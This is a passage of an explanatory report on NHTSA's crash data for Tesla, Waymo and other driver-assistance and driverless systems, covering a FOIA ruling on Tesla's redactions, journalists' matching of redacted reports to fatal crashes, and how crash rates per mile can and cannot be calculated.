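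NHTSA's past conduct also helped Tesla's case for keeping the text secret. The agency had "routinely" granted the company's confidentiality requests, with few exceptions, and the court found that Tesla could reasonably rely on this. The finding suggests that NHTSA could weaken future claims by scrutinising them more closely and warning companies that it may refuse.

The court sided with the judges who require a showing of genuine harm to a company's economic or business interests. It accepted that publishing Tesla's versions and narratives would cause competitive harm, as Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) also reports. For the ODD field, it found a genuine dispute about whether publication would cause any foreseeable harm. The entry is little more than a yes or a no, so it is hard to see how a rival could copy anything from it.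 But it could be one of the most useful fields for a safety analyst, because if many crashes happened outside the ODD, the carmaker might need to stop drivers from using the system there.

The court was also sceptical about keeping locations secret. The Post had asked for coordinates, addresses and postcodes. The court found that the privacy interest was "at most, barely greater than de minimis" (almost too small to count), because the spreadsheet doesn't identify anyone by itself. But the court wanted more information before weighing that interest against the public's.

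| Information | Legal ground | Result in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's system versions | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's narratives | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's ODD field | Exemption 4 | NHTSA has not shown foreseeable harm |
| Other manufacturers' redacted information | Exemption 4 | NHTSA has not shown that it is confidential |
| Exact crash locations | Exemption 6 | The court needs more information |

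FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The court found that NHTSA had met this requirement, so the Post could not use it to get narratives with only the sensitive phrases removed.

The ruling didn't immediately make the ODD field public. When a court finds a genuine dispute of fact, it normally needs more evidence before it can order release. More than five months later, on 1 September 2026, Fred Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) still listed the field among those that Tesla redacts on virtually all its reports.

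### How much each company redacts

Lambert, of the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, found that Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld essentially none. Lambert describes Tesla as the only company with a large number of reports that hides everything.

Tesla's redactions matter much more than one company's normally would, because Tesla files so many of the reports. Lambert attributes roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports to Tesla, or nearly 4,000 crashes. If so, the whole industry has reported about 4,700 crashes, and at most about 700 have a readable narrative. A study of Level 2 crashes that relies on narratives therefore mostly covers the companies that report few crashes, and it can't show whether Tesla's system has the same faults as theirs.

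By Lambert's count, the 99.9% figure holds for every year since 2019, although the Order dates from 2021. The years are probably when the crashes happened, since a company that hears of an old crash may still have to report it. Other analysts can repeat the count using the public file's column that marks CBI claims in the narrative.

Lambert's figures don't cover Tesla's robotaxis, which NHTSA classifies as ADS vehicles. Some of Tesla's 2026 reports on robotaxi crashes have readable narratives, so the company doesn't treat every crash description as too sensitive to publish.

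Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, supported renewing the Order but objected to these redactions in its comments to NHTSA. It argued that narratives can help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred. NHTSA replied that it was bound by federal law and its own regulations, and kept all three exceptions. Federal law does restrict the release of confidential information, but NHTSA wrote the regulations and decides whether to grant each confidentiality claim. Journalists have used the unredacted fields to identify some of the crashes in redacted reports.

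### Does publication harm competitors?

The other carmakers' reports are the best available test of Tesla's claim about harm. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota all sell cars with driver assistance and compete with Tesla and one another. If crash narratives gave rivals valuable engineering knowledge, these companies would have good reason to withhold theirs, and the Order lets them ask to do so. Their decision not to withhold them suggests that an ordinary crash description has little commercial value. Readers might learn that a car in the right lane hit a stopped lorry at night, which they could also learn from a police report.

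Tesla can reasonably reply that it has much more to reveal than other carmakers. A rival could learn little from a few dozen narratives, but several thousand, each linked to a software version, might show which updates reduced a particular kind of crash. Companies with few reports could also publish them with little harm to their reputations. The example of other carmakers is therefore stronger evidence against withholding whole narratives than against withholding software versions.

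NHTSA could separate a narrative's technical details from its account of the crash. Tesla could bracket any version number or other technical detail and leave the road, the vehicles' movements and the outcome readable. The Order already asks for something close to this when it tells companies to make narrow confidentiality claims. The court's ruling permits NHTSA to withhold the narratives from the Post, but it doesn't show that every sentence in them would help a competitor.

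Waymo's record suggests that a company can keep some of what it tells a regulator confidential. In January 2022 it sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, to stop the release of parts of its permit application after someone requested the documents under the state's public records law. They included Waymo's exchanges with the DMV about how its cars handle emergencies, what happens if a car leaves its approved area, and how the company analyses crashes. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets and that disclosure would discourage companies from being open with regulators. A Sacramento court granted it a preliminary injunction in February 2022.

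Most of Waymo's crash narratives in the federal file are readable, and the company has also disclosed its system version, though only as "5th Gen". Waymo went to court to protect its explanations of how its system works, but it publishes accounts of what its cars did on public roads. Other companies' reports could also keep technical explanations confidential while making accounts of incidents public. However, Waymo's fleet has recording equipment and trained staff, so it may be easier for Waymo than for a carmaker to write a precise account without disclosing anything else.

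Waymo's point about openness with regulators is more persuasive for a permit application than for a crash report. A company that expects publication is still legally required to file a crash report, but it could write a vaguer one, because the Order doesn't specify how much detail a narrative must contain. It might write two bland sentences for the public file and tell NHTSA the rest by telephone. Even then, an analyst would learn more from those sentences than from a redaction notice.

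Tesla's warning that outsiders may draw flawed conclusions is fair, since the reports have no mileage and many are incomplete. But secrecy can also stop outsiders from checking a flawed conclusion that is already public. In 2017, NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, its lane-steering feature. The safety researcher Randy Whitfield asked for the underlying data, and NHTSA refused. In September 2018, a federal judge found the agency's argument for refusing unpersuasive, according to Salon (2019). After obtaining the records, Whitfield concluded that NHTSA had used only a limited part of the data, and that the full data indicated a higher crash rate after Autosteer was installed.

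## How have journalists identified the crashes behind redacted reports?

Journalists identify the crash behind a redacted report by matching the fields that Tesla leaves unredacted with police statements and local news about the same crash, a method called record linkage. A match gives the exact day and place of the crash. It can also reveal that driver assistance was engaged in what police and the press had described as an ordinary accident. The narrative, software version and ODD field stay hidden, so a match alone rarely explains why the crash happened.

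### From counting reports to finding crashes

For their June 2023 Washington Post investigation, Faiz Siddiqui and Jeremy Merrill mainly counted crashes in NHTSA's data. They found 736 US crashes since 2019 involving Teslas on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, according to Public Citizen's *Read this article about Tesla’s autopilot feature*. Pixel Envy's blog post *Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ System Is Likely Involved in Fatal Crashes More Often* quotes the Post's count of at least 17 fatal incidents, 11 of them since May 2022, and five serious injuries. A year earlier, the authorities' first partial count had included only three deaths definitively linked to Autopilot. Six of the 17 fatal incidents happened before May 2022, so some of the increase probably came from older crashes that the first count had missed or had not tied to the system.

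Readers could easily overinterpret the figures. Common Dreams' *Tesla Leads Industry for Crashes and Deaths Involving Driver-Assistance Tech* described the crashes as "causing 17 deaths", although it also included NHTSA's caution that a report doesn't establish blame. George Mason University's *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* (2023) reports that Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at the university, told the Post that Tesla was having more severe and fatal crashes "than people in a normal data set". But the Level 2 reporting triggers select for severe crashes, so the data would contain a high share of them even if the cars were no more dangerous than others.

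In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reconstructed 222 crashes by collecting police crash reports from the states and matching them with Tesla's filings. In 44 of these the Tesla had veered suddenly, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. The reporters also obtained video and data from some crashed cars. Police write reports on many crashes that never make the news, so this method can identify many non-fatal crashes as well as fatal ones. It is slow, though, and depends on which police forces release their files.

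### Electrek's project

In 2026, Electrek began publishing a series that matches Tesla's redacted reports to known crashes. Nearly all were fatal crashes that police and the press had described without mentioning driver assistance. Tesla does not redact the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash or time of day. The time is in UTC, the international reference time, so Electrek's Lambert first converts it to local time and compares it with the time police gave. He then checks that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome agree, and that no other crash that month fits. Electrek also asks the investigating police force for its records.

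By 15 October the project's main page listed nine fatal crashes.

| Place | What happened | Speed Tesla logged |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | A Model 3 left a street and hit a disused pool | 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | A lorry hit a Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway | 0 mph |
| Mesa, Arizona | A pickup hit a Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway | 0 mph |
| Batavia, Illinois | A Model Y turned left into a pickup | 24 mph |
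| Moraine, Ohio | A Model X struck a motorcyclist at a junction | Not listed |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | A Model 3 passed a stop sign and hit a car | 4 mph |
| Vinemont, Alabama | A Model Y left the road and hit two trees | 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | A Model Y left a motorway and hit a guardrail | 73 mph |
| Vineland, New Jersey | A Model Y crossed a median into oncoming traffic | Not listed |

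In a separate article, *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) matched four fatal crashes from July 2026, in which seven people died. Three of the seven died in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, where a Model 3 turned left across the path of a motorcycle. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more matches on 18 November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. If none of these crashes appears twice, the project had identified 16 by then.

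Journalists make most matches by starting with a report and looking for the news story. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the Vineland crash was matched in the opposite order. Electrek had seen news of the crash and noted that it was missing from the federal data. Tesla's report then appeared in NHTSA's next release. Starting from news stories can also help to estimate how many reports are missing.

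The project can also help investigators. Electrek told the police in Batavia that Tesla had reported the system as engaged. The police replied that the crash was still under investigation and that the county prosecutor was reviewing it.

### One match from start to finish

Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* shows how the method works by describing both the Buena Vista Township crash and the redacted report matched to it.

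1. **Read the open fields.** Tesla reported a fatal crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, in July 2025. The car was a 2019 Model 3, the time was 22:54 UTC and the speed before the crash was 4 mph.
2. **Convert the time.** New Jersey is four hours behind UTC in July, so 22:54 becomes 6:54 p.m. An analyst who used the winter difference of five hours would get 5:54 p.m. and might reject the right crash.
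3. **Search police statements and local news.** State police said that troopers had been called to a junction in the township at about 6:57 p.m. on Sunday 6 July. A Model 3 had failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic, killing its 82-year-old driver.
4. **Compare the two accounts.** The township, month, model and fatal outcome agree. The times are three minutes apart, a natural delay between a crash and a call to the police.
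5. **Look for other crashes that fit.** Electrek found no other fatal Tesla crash in the township that month.

The last step is the hardest to do well, because a search for "fatal Tesla crash" can miss a rival candidate. Three kinds are worth checking:

- **A crash in a neighbouring town**, in case Tesla entered the wrong place. Vineland borders the township, and the project later matched a fatal Tesla crash there, but that car was a 2021 Model Y.
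- **A fatal crash where the press didn't name the make.** In Moraine, every outlet called the car "a sedan", so a search for Teslas would not have found it.
- **A crash that the press reported as non-fatal**, where someone died of their injuries later.

A police list of all the township's serious crashes that month would cover the last two better than a news search.

The agreement on time is strong evidence. If crashes were spread evenly over the day, an unrelated crash would have about a 1 in 240 chance of falling within three minutes of the logged time. Crashes cluster at busy hours, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but an unrelated crash would also have to involve the same model in the same small township in the same month.

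The match would be false if the police report showed a different model year, or if another fatal Model 3 crash in the township fit the time better. A conflict with the published part of the vehicle identification number would also rule it out.

The reported speed of 4 mph is odd, because a car moving that slowly would be unlikely to set off its airbags or kill someone in another car. Electrek suggests that the figure was recorded before the impact. That is plausible, but if so, an analyst can't use the speed column to find out how fast the car was going when it hit the Civic.

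### Weaker matches and look-alikes

Some published matches are more certain than others. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* covers the Pattonsburg crash, and other articles in the series give the times of the Moraine, Vinemont and Batavia crashes.

| Crash | Tesla's time (UTC) | Local time | Time from police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buena Vista Township | 22:54 | 6:54 p.m. | About 6:57 p.m. |
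| Moraine | 00:09 | 8:09 p.m. the evening before | About 8:15 p.m. |
| Pattonsburg | 20:03 | 3:03 p.m. | About 3 p.m. |
| Vinemont | 02:09 | 8:09 p.m. the evening before | Between about 7:40 and 8:46 p.m. |
| Batavia | 12:54 | 7:54 a.m. | About 4:19 p.m. |

Electrek reports that troopers could only place the Vinemont crash within a 66-minute period. On the same simple assumption, an unrelated crash would fall within that period about once in 22 tries, so the time adds less support in this case.

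Electrek accepted the Moraine match because it was the city's only fatal motorcycle crash that month. The time fits well, but the vehicle fits less well because a Model X is an SUV and the press had described a sedan. Witnesses and reporters often get such details wrong, so the police record of the vehicle would be useful.

In Batavia the times conflict by eight hours and 25 minutes. A time-zone mistake should produce a gap of whole hours, so it probably doesn't explain this one. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* acknowledges the conflict and relies on the other fields. Tesla reported a fatal crash in the same city and month, in which a 2026 Model Y turning left at a junction hit a pickup. Two such crashes in a small city in one month would be very unlikely, so the time field is more likely to be wrong than the match.

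The Lake Mary and Mesa crashes both involved a 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway, and both killed the driver in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) gives the local times as about 9:25 p.m. in Florida (about 01:25 UTC) and just after 3 a.m. in Arizona (about 10:00 UTC). Without the city and the time, an analyst could match either report to either death.

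Recording times in UTC can also put a crash in a different month. If a car crashes in Florida at 9 p.m. on 31 October, it is already 1 November in UTC. An analyst who searches only the reported month may miss such a crash, depending on how the company filled in the date.

### Why the matched crashes are not a fair sample

Matching reports to news stories works best for fatal crashes, because they usually get a police statement and at least one local story. A crash that breaks someone's wrist may get neither. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, only four of them fatal. Matching all four would still leave 98% of that month's crashes unidentified. The project's 16 matches come from a file with nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes, including 1,043 from 2025 and 826 from the first half of 2026, by Electrek's count.

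Fatal crashes are also more likely than others to involve high speeds and people who aren't in a car, such as motorcyclists. So if a quarter of the matched crashes involved a left turn, the share among all driver-assistance crashes could still be different.

Journalists can also more easily show that a crash was the only one of its kind in a township than in Los Angeles, where several fatal Tesla crashes might happen in a month. Most of the places on Electrek's list are small. Roads there are often faster and darker than city streets, so the list could make road departures look more common than they are.

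Choosing crashes where nobody had mentioned driver assistance creates a less obvious bias. It leaves out cases where Tesla or the authorities have already published evidence about the driver's actions. Some of that evidence clears the software, so the remaining cases could make the software look worse than a full set would.

Larger collections have the same problem if they also depend on news coverage. Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, a public list, had listed 772 deaths in crashes involving Teslas by November 2025 and linked 65 of them to Autopilot. It includes only deaths that received news coverage. Lists like this can help an analyst find crashes that might match a redacted report, but they can't show how often driver assistance leads to or prevents a crash.

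### Engaged does not mean caused

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, which also works on city streets. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings in July. According to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that this overrode the system and that the car reached more than 70 mph.

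Tesla had already said that the driver overrode the system, and the NTSB's preliminary findings support that account, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026) reports that they also match what county police had found. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) draws the natural conclusion in its title, but a preliminary report doesn't give the agency's final view of the cause.

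Without this evidence, an analyst could easily have misread the crash. The public file would show a fatal crash at over 70 mph with driver assistance engaged, but the details that clear the software would be in the redacted narrative. The form has no column for whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. Any of the crashes Electrek matched could have a similar explanation, or one that counts against Tesla.

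In the Clute crash, for example, Tesla logged 104 mph on an ordinary street, and police thought the 23-year-old driver had suffered a medical episode. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* considers whether the system contributed, the logged speed was wrong, or the driver fell ill and pressed the accelerator. The last explanation seems most likely if the speed is right, because neither Autopilot nor FSD normally drives at 104 mph on a residential street.

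The two cars that stopped on motorways are harder to explain. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* suggests that the Lake Mary car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known complaint about Autopilot, but says the driver may also have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Mesa crash as nearly identical. The resemblance is a good reason for NHTSA to ask Tesla for both cars' logs, but it doesn't show that the crashes had the same cause.

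Tesla's newer reports mark the system as "Verified Engaged", which Electrek takes to mean that telemetry confirmed it was on. This is better evidence than a customer's recollection, but because of the Order's 30-second window, even a verified entry may not show what was steering at impact. This weakens Electrek's argument that the Batavia car was almost certainly running FSD because basic Autopilot can't turn left at a junction. If the driver had switched Autopilot off ten seconds before the crash and turned by hand, the report could look the same.

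Early reports can be wrong about whether an automated driving system was engaged. In 2022, NHTSA's data linked 11 deaths over about four months to automated driving technology, ten of them in crashes involving Teslas. The eleventh involved a Ford pickup, but Ford later determined that the truck didn't have the system, according to Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022). News stories also can't reliably establish which software was running. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the system in the Texas crash Autopilot, while ABC13 Houston calls it FSD.

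A manufacturer can be found liable even if the driver was pressing the accelerator. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) compares the Texas crash with the Benavides case, about a fatal 2019 crash in Florida in which the driver was also pressing the accelerator. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2023), a reply to a later Washington Post article, said that Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph and the driver was holding it at 60. The car had warned the driver that cruise control would not brake. A jury still found Tesla partly liable in 2025.

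The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should have stopped drivers from switching Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work. That argument would be harder to make about the Texas crash, because FSD is designed to work in a much wider range of places and conditions. A plaintiff could still argue that the car should respond differently when a driver floors the accelerator towards a house. The NTSB's finding about the pedal establishes what the driver did, but not whether a better design would have prevented the death.

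Investigators can answer more of these questions with vehicle logs than with linkage. In its earlier investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA used crash recorders and other vehicle data to study drivers' responses in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The agency also estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and found that it was at least five seconds in 59 of them. These figures suggest that many drivers had time to react but weren't paying attention, which no one could have inferred from the city, month and speed.

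Police files may not fill this gap, even when a force releases them. Electrek has asked several forces whether Tesla gave them raw telemetry or only its own interpretation. If they received only an interpretation, a journalist who matches Tesla's report with the police file may be comparing two accounts from Tesla.

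## Can crash rates be calculated from the data?

Crash rates cannot be calculated from NHTSA's public file alone, because a rate is crashes divided by miles driven and the file does not include mileage. A company's crash count can rise because its cars drive worse or because they drive more. When a fleet is growing quickly, the extra miles are usually the main reason.

The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls, as happened with Waymo between 2023 and 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked for crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 16 involving driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 47 in 2024. But Waymo's driverless miles grew from 9.1 million to 40.0 million, so the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles to 1.18.

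Total miles are only a rough measure of exposure. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a system that meets more complex conditions has more opportunities to fail. A mile in central San Francisco has more cyclists and junctions than a mile in a Phoenix suburb, so an analyst also needs to know where the fleet drove.

### Why NHTSA does not collect mileage

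NHTSA objected to adding mileage because it would change the focus and create extra work for companies, and because the agency can request the figure during an investigation. But mileage would also help officials decide what to investigate. Suppose reports of one company's cars hitting stopped lorries rise from five a quarter to fifteen. The driving system may have got worse, or the fleet may have tripled in size. If officials ask for mileage only after opening an investigation, they won't know which explanation is right when they decide whether to open one.

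Reporting mileage would probably be a modest amount of extra work for ADS companies. NHTSA expects 67 of them to file crash reports. If each also filed its mileage once a month, and this took the two hours that NHTSA allows for a crash report, the total would be about 1,600 hours a year. That would add 8% to the 19,208 hours that the agency estimates for the whole scheme. Monthly filing would also bring back some paperwork that NHTSA has just abolished, since companies no longer have to file in months when they have no crashes to report. Mileage would be harder to collect for Level 2 systems, because a carmaker can count the miles its customers drive with the system engaged only if their cars send back that information.

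The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, commented on the renewal. In a study by its researchers, Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other operators published little or no mileage. Their sample had 64 driverless Waymo crashes that might have been reported to the police and 41 from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but they couldn't compare the two companies' crash rates without Cruise's mileage. They want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation.

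### Where analysts find miles instead

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures. Its online data hub lists 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Analysts can download these totals with a list of the NHTSA report numbers that Waymo counted under each type of outcome. The list includes the day and location of each crash, which NHTSA's file omits.

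Waymo's mileage totals leave out miles with a safety driver at the wheel. They also don't separate trips with passengers from empty ones or show mileage by software version, so an outsider can't tell whether a new release crashes more often per mile. Waymo publishes the figures voluntarily, so it could stop at any time.

California's regulators are another source of mileage data, but their requirements differ. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, explain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report mileage during testing. Once a company moved to commercial deployment, it had to report only crashes to the DMV, so the DMV's files stopped including its mileage just as the service began to grow. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, required quarterly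 mileage reports from driverless fleets that carried the public.

Chen and Shladover used these filings to compare crash rates on San Francisco streets up to August 2023. Driverless Waymo cars had a lower rate than Uber's human drivers, and driverless Cruise cars had a higher one. The researchers considered the samples too small to show whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

Chen and Shladover's human baseline also shows how unreliable this source can be. They used Uber's figures for 2020 because Lyft's were only 30% complete. The following year, both companies redacted so much that neither's figures were more than about 30% complete. For 2020, Chen and Shladover counted every Uber crash in San Francisco, but only the miles from trips that both started and ended there. If a car crashed in the city on its way from the airport, the crash counted but the miles did not, which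 would overstate the crash rate of Uber's drivers.

California has since adopted broader reporting rules, according to Lin and colleagues, so analysts should be careful when comparing data from before and after the change. The state's filings also don't include miles a company drives in Texas or Arizona.

For Level 2 systems, researchers long had to rely on Tesla's quarterly safety reports, which gave the average miles between crashes but not the number of crashes or the total miles. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined the reports up to the end of 2023 and found that Tesla had revised its past figures in January 2023. The revised crash rate with Autopilot engaged was 10.8% lower for one quarter and 12.7% higher for another. Tesla said the earlier data had included events in which no airbag or similar restraint deployed, events counted twice,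 and invalid or duplicated mileage.

For driving without Autopilot, Tesla had originally published one crash rate for cars using active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and another for cars without them. The revision replaced these with a single rate. If the underlying data had stayed the same, the new rate would have to lie between the two old ones, but in eight of the 11 quarters it was higher than both. In the second quarter of 2019, for example, the old rates were 45.7 and 70.9 crashes per 100 million miles, and the new one was 71.4.

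Goodall also examined the first quarter of 2020, when the old rates were 44.1 with active safety features and 64.1 without, and the combined rate was 61.3. He calculated that cars would have had to drive about six times as many miles without the features as with them to produce this average. Yet Tesla's emergency braking switches on by default at the start of every drive. Tesla may have used an unusual definition of "active safety features" or left out some crashes, but outsiders couldn't tell which without the raw crash counts and miles.

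Even with consistent figures, comparing Tesla's crash rates with and without Autopilot would be unfair to human drivers. Until November 2022, people used Autopilot almost entirely on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

### Four cities and the wrong number of miles

Insurers need crash rates to price robotaxi cover. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026. Jang estimated from Waymo's public totals that the company's driverless cars drove about 116 million miles in those cities over the same period. The resulting rate is 5.6 crashes per million miles.

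City rates ranged from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, where Jang counted 74 crashes over an estimated 7.29 million miles. Austin's count is small enough for chance to matter. Analysts usually measure the effect of chance with a Poisson model, which assumes that crashes happen independently at a steady average rate. With 74 observed crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number is 58.1 to 92.9. Dividing by 7.29 gives 8.0 to 12.7 crashes per million miles. On these figures, Austin's rate was well above the four-city average, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

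However, the interval accounts only for chance in the number of crashes and assumes that the mileage is right. Jang had no city-level mileage for the study period, so he split the 116 million miles among the cities in proportion to all the driverless miles Waymo had driven in each up to December 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%. Waymo had started there later than in Phoenix, so Austin's share of recent miles was larger than that, and the method gave Austin too few miles and Phoenix too many.

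Waymo's mileage totals at different dates allow a better estimate. EVMagz, a trade site, reported 3.22 million miles for Austin up to June 2025. Jang's share implies about 10.8 million by December, so Waymo drove about 7.5 million miles there in six months, more than Jang allotted to the whole period from July 2025 to April 2026. Waymo's Austin total reached 21.1 million by June 2026. If Waymo drove the 10.3 million miles of the first half of 2026 at an even pace, it drove 6.9 million of them from January to April. That makes 14.4 million miles for the whole period, almost twice Jang's figure. The same method gives new estimates for the other cities.

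| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Miles from dated totals (millions) | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 7.0 | 42.9 | 5.9 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.9 | 37.9 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.2 | 40.9 | 4.5 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 5.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | 136.1 | 4.8 |

Austin's rate halves and falls below San Francisco's. Its new Poisson range, 4.0 to 6.5, doesn't overlap the old one, so the error in the miles affected the rate more than chance variation in the crash count did.

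The new figures are still estimates. They leave out June 2025 miles, although Jang's count includes crashes from that month, and if the fleet was growing, they may assign too many of the 2026 miles to the months before May. But the total agrees with Waymo (2026), which put its driverless mileage at more than 220 million by the end of March, including Atlanta. Jang tested other totals, from 100 million to 130 million miles, which give rates of 6.5 to 5.0 (the paper prints 6.3 to 4.8), but changing the total doesn't correct the division between cities.

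The crash counts may also not match the mileage, which includes only driverless miles. Jang kept Waymo's reports in which the ADS was verified as engaged, and doesn't mention removing those with a safety driver aboard. Any such crashes left in the count would raise the rates.

An insurer couldn't set prices directly from any of these rates, because most crashes that a company must report to NHTSA never lead to a claim against it. Jang cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that found only 11 liability claims over 25.3 million miles, or about 0.43 per million miles.

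### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

A rate of 4.8 crashes per million miles also can't be compared with the usual figures for human drivers, because people don't report most minor crashes to the police. A fair comparison has to cover similar roads and similar crashes, and count the crashes in the same way.

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same four urban areas. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in that period, so the researchers removed motorway crashes and miles from the human data. To apply a similar reporting threshold to both groups, they read the narrative of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors that an ordinary car wouldn't have. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer,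 and they counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises Waymo's crash count.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
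| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, which give a Poisson range of 0.4 to 13.0 per million miles, so Waymo could have been much safer than human drivers there or much more dangerous. The overall result is far more precise, with a 95% range of 60% to 75% lower than the human rate. It also doesn't depend on Waymo driving more in some cities than others. If human drivers had divided their miles between the four areas as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still have been 67% lower.

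The reporting threshold greatly affects the calculated crash rate. The sample had 372 driverless Waymo crashes before the researchers excluded those that people would not have reported. Dividing all 372 by Waymo's miles gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. An analyst who compared every crash in the federal file with police data would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion.

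The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 of its crashes would have to be reportable instead of 64, which means the researchers would have had to misjudge 45% of the crashes they set aside. Police involvement offers a rough test of their judgement, and the federal file shows it in 16% of all the ADS crashes they judged unreportable. If the same share applied to the driverless Waymo crashes they set aside, and all of the crashes involving police belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

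Differences between the roads are harder to rule out. The San Francisco urban area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate at the time. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage for each type of road, so the researchers couldn't adjust for this. Their method also required reading the crash narratives, so they couldn't use it on Tesla's Level 2 crashes even if Tesla published its mileage.

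Analysts also need to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company reports each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. If it were compared with the first, a fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look worse than human drivers when it was better.

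Fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison at this scale. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one, with a one-in-three chance of none, so the fact that Waymo had none is weak evidence. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

### Waymo's own comparison

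Waymo's researchers have published their own comparisons with human drivers. The latest paper, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides the crashes into 11 types. Waymo applies the same approach to newer data on its hub. For the period up to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate was also 82% lower for crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% lower for crashes with a serious injury or death.

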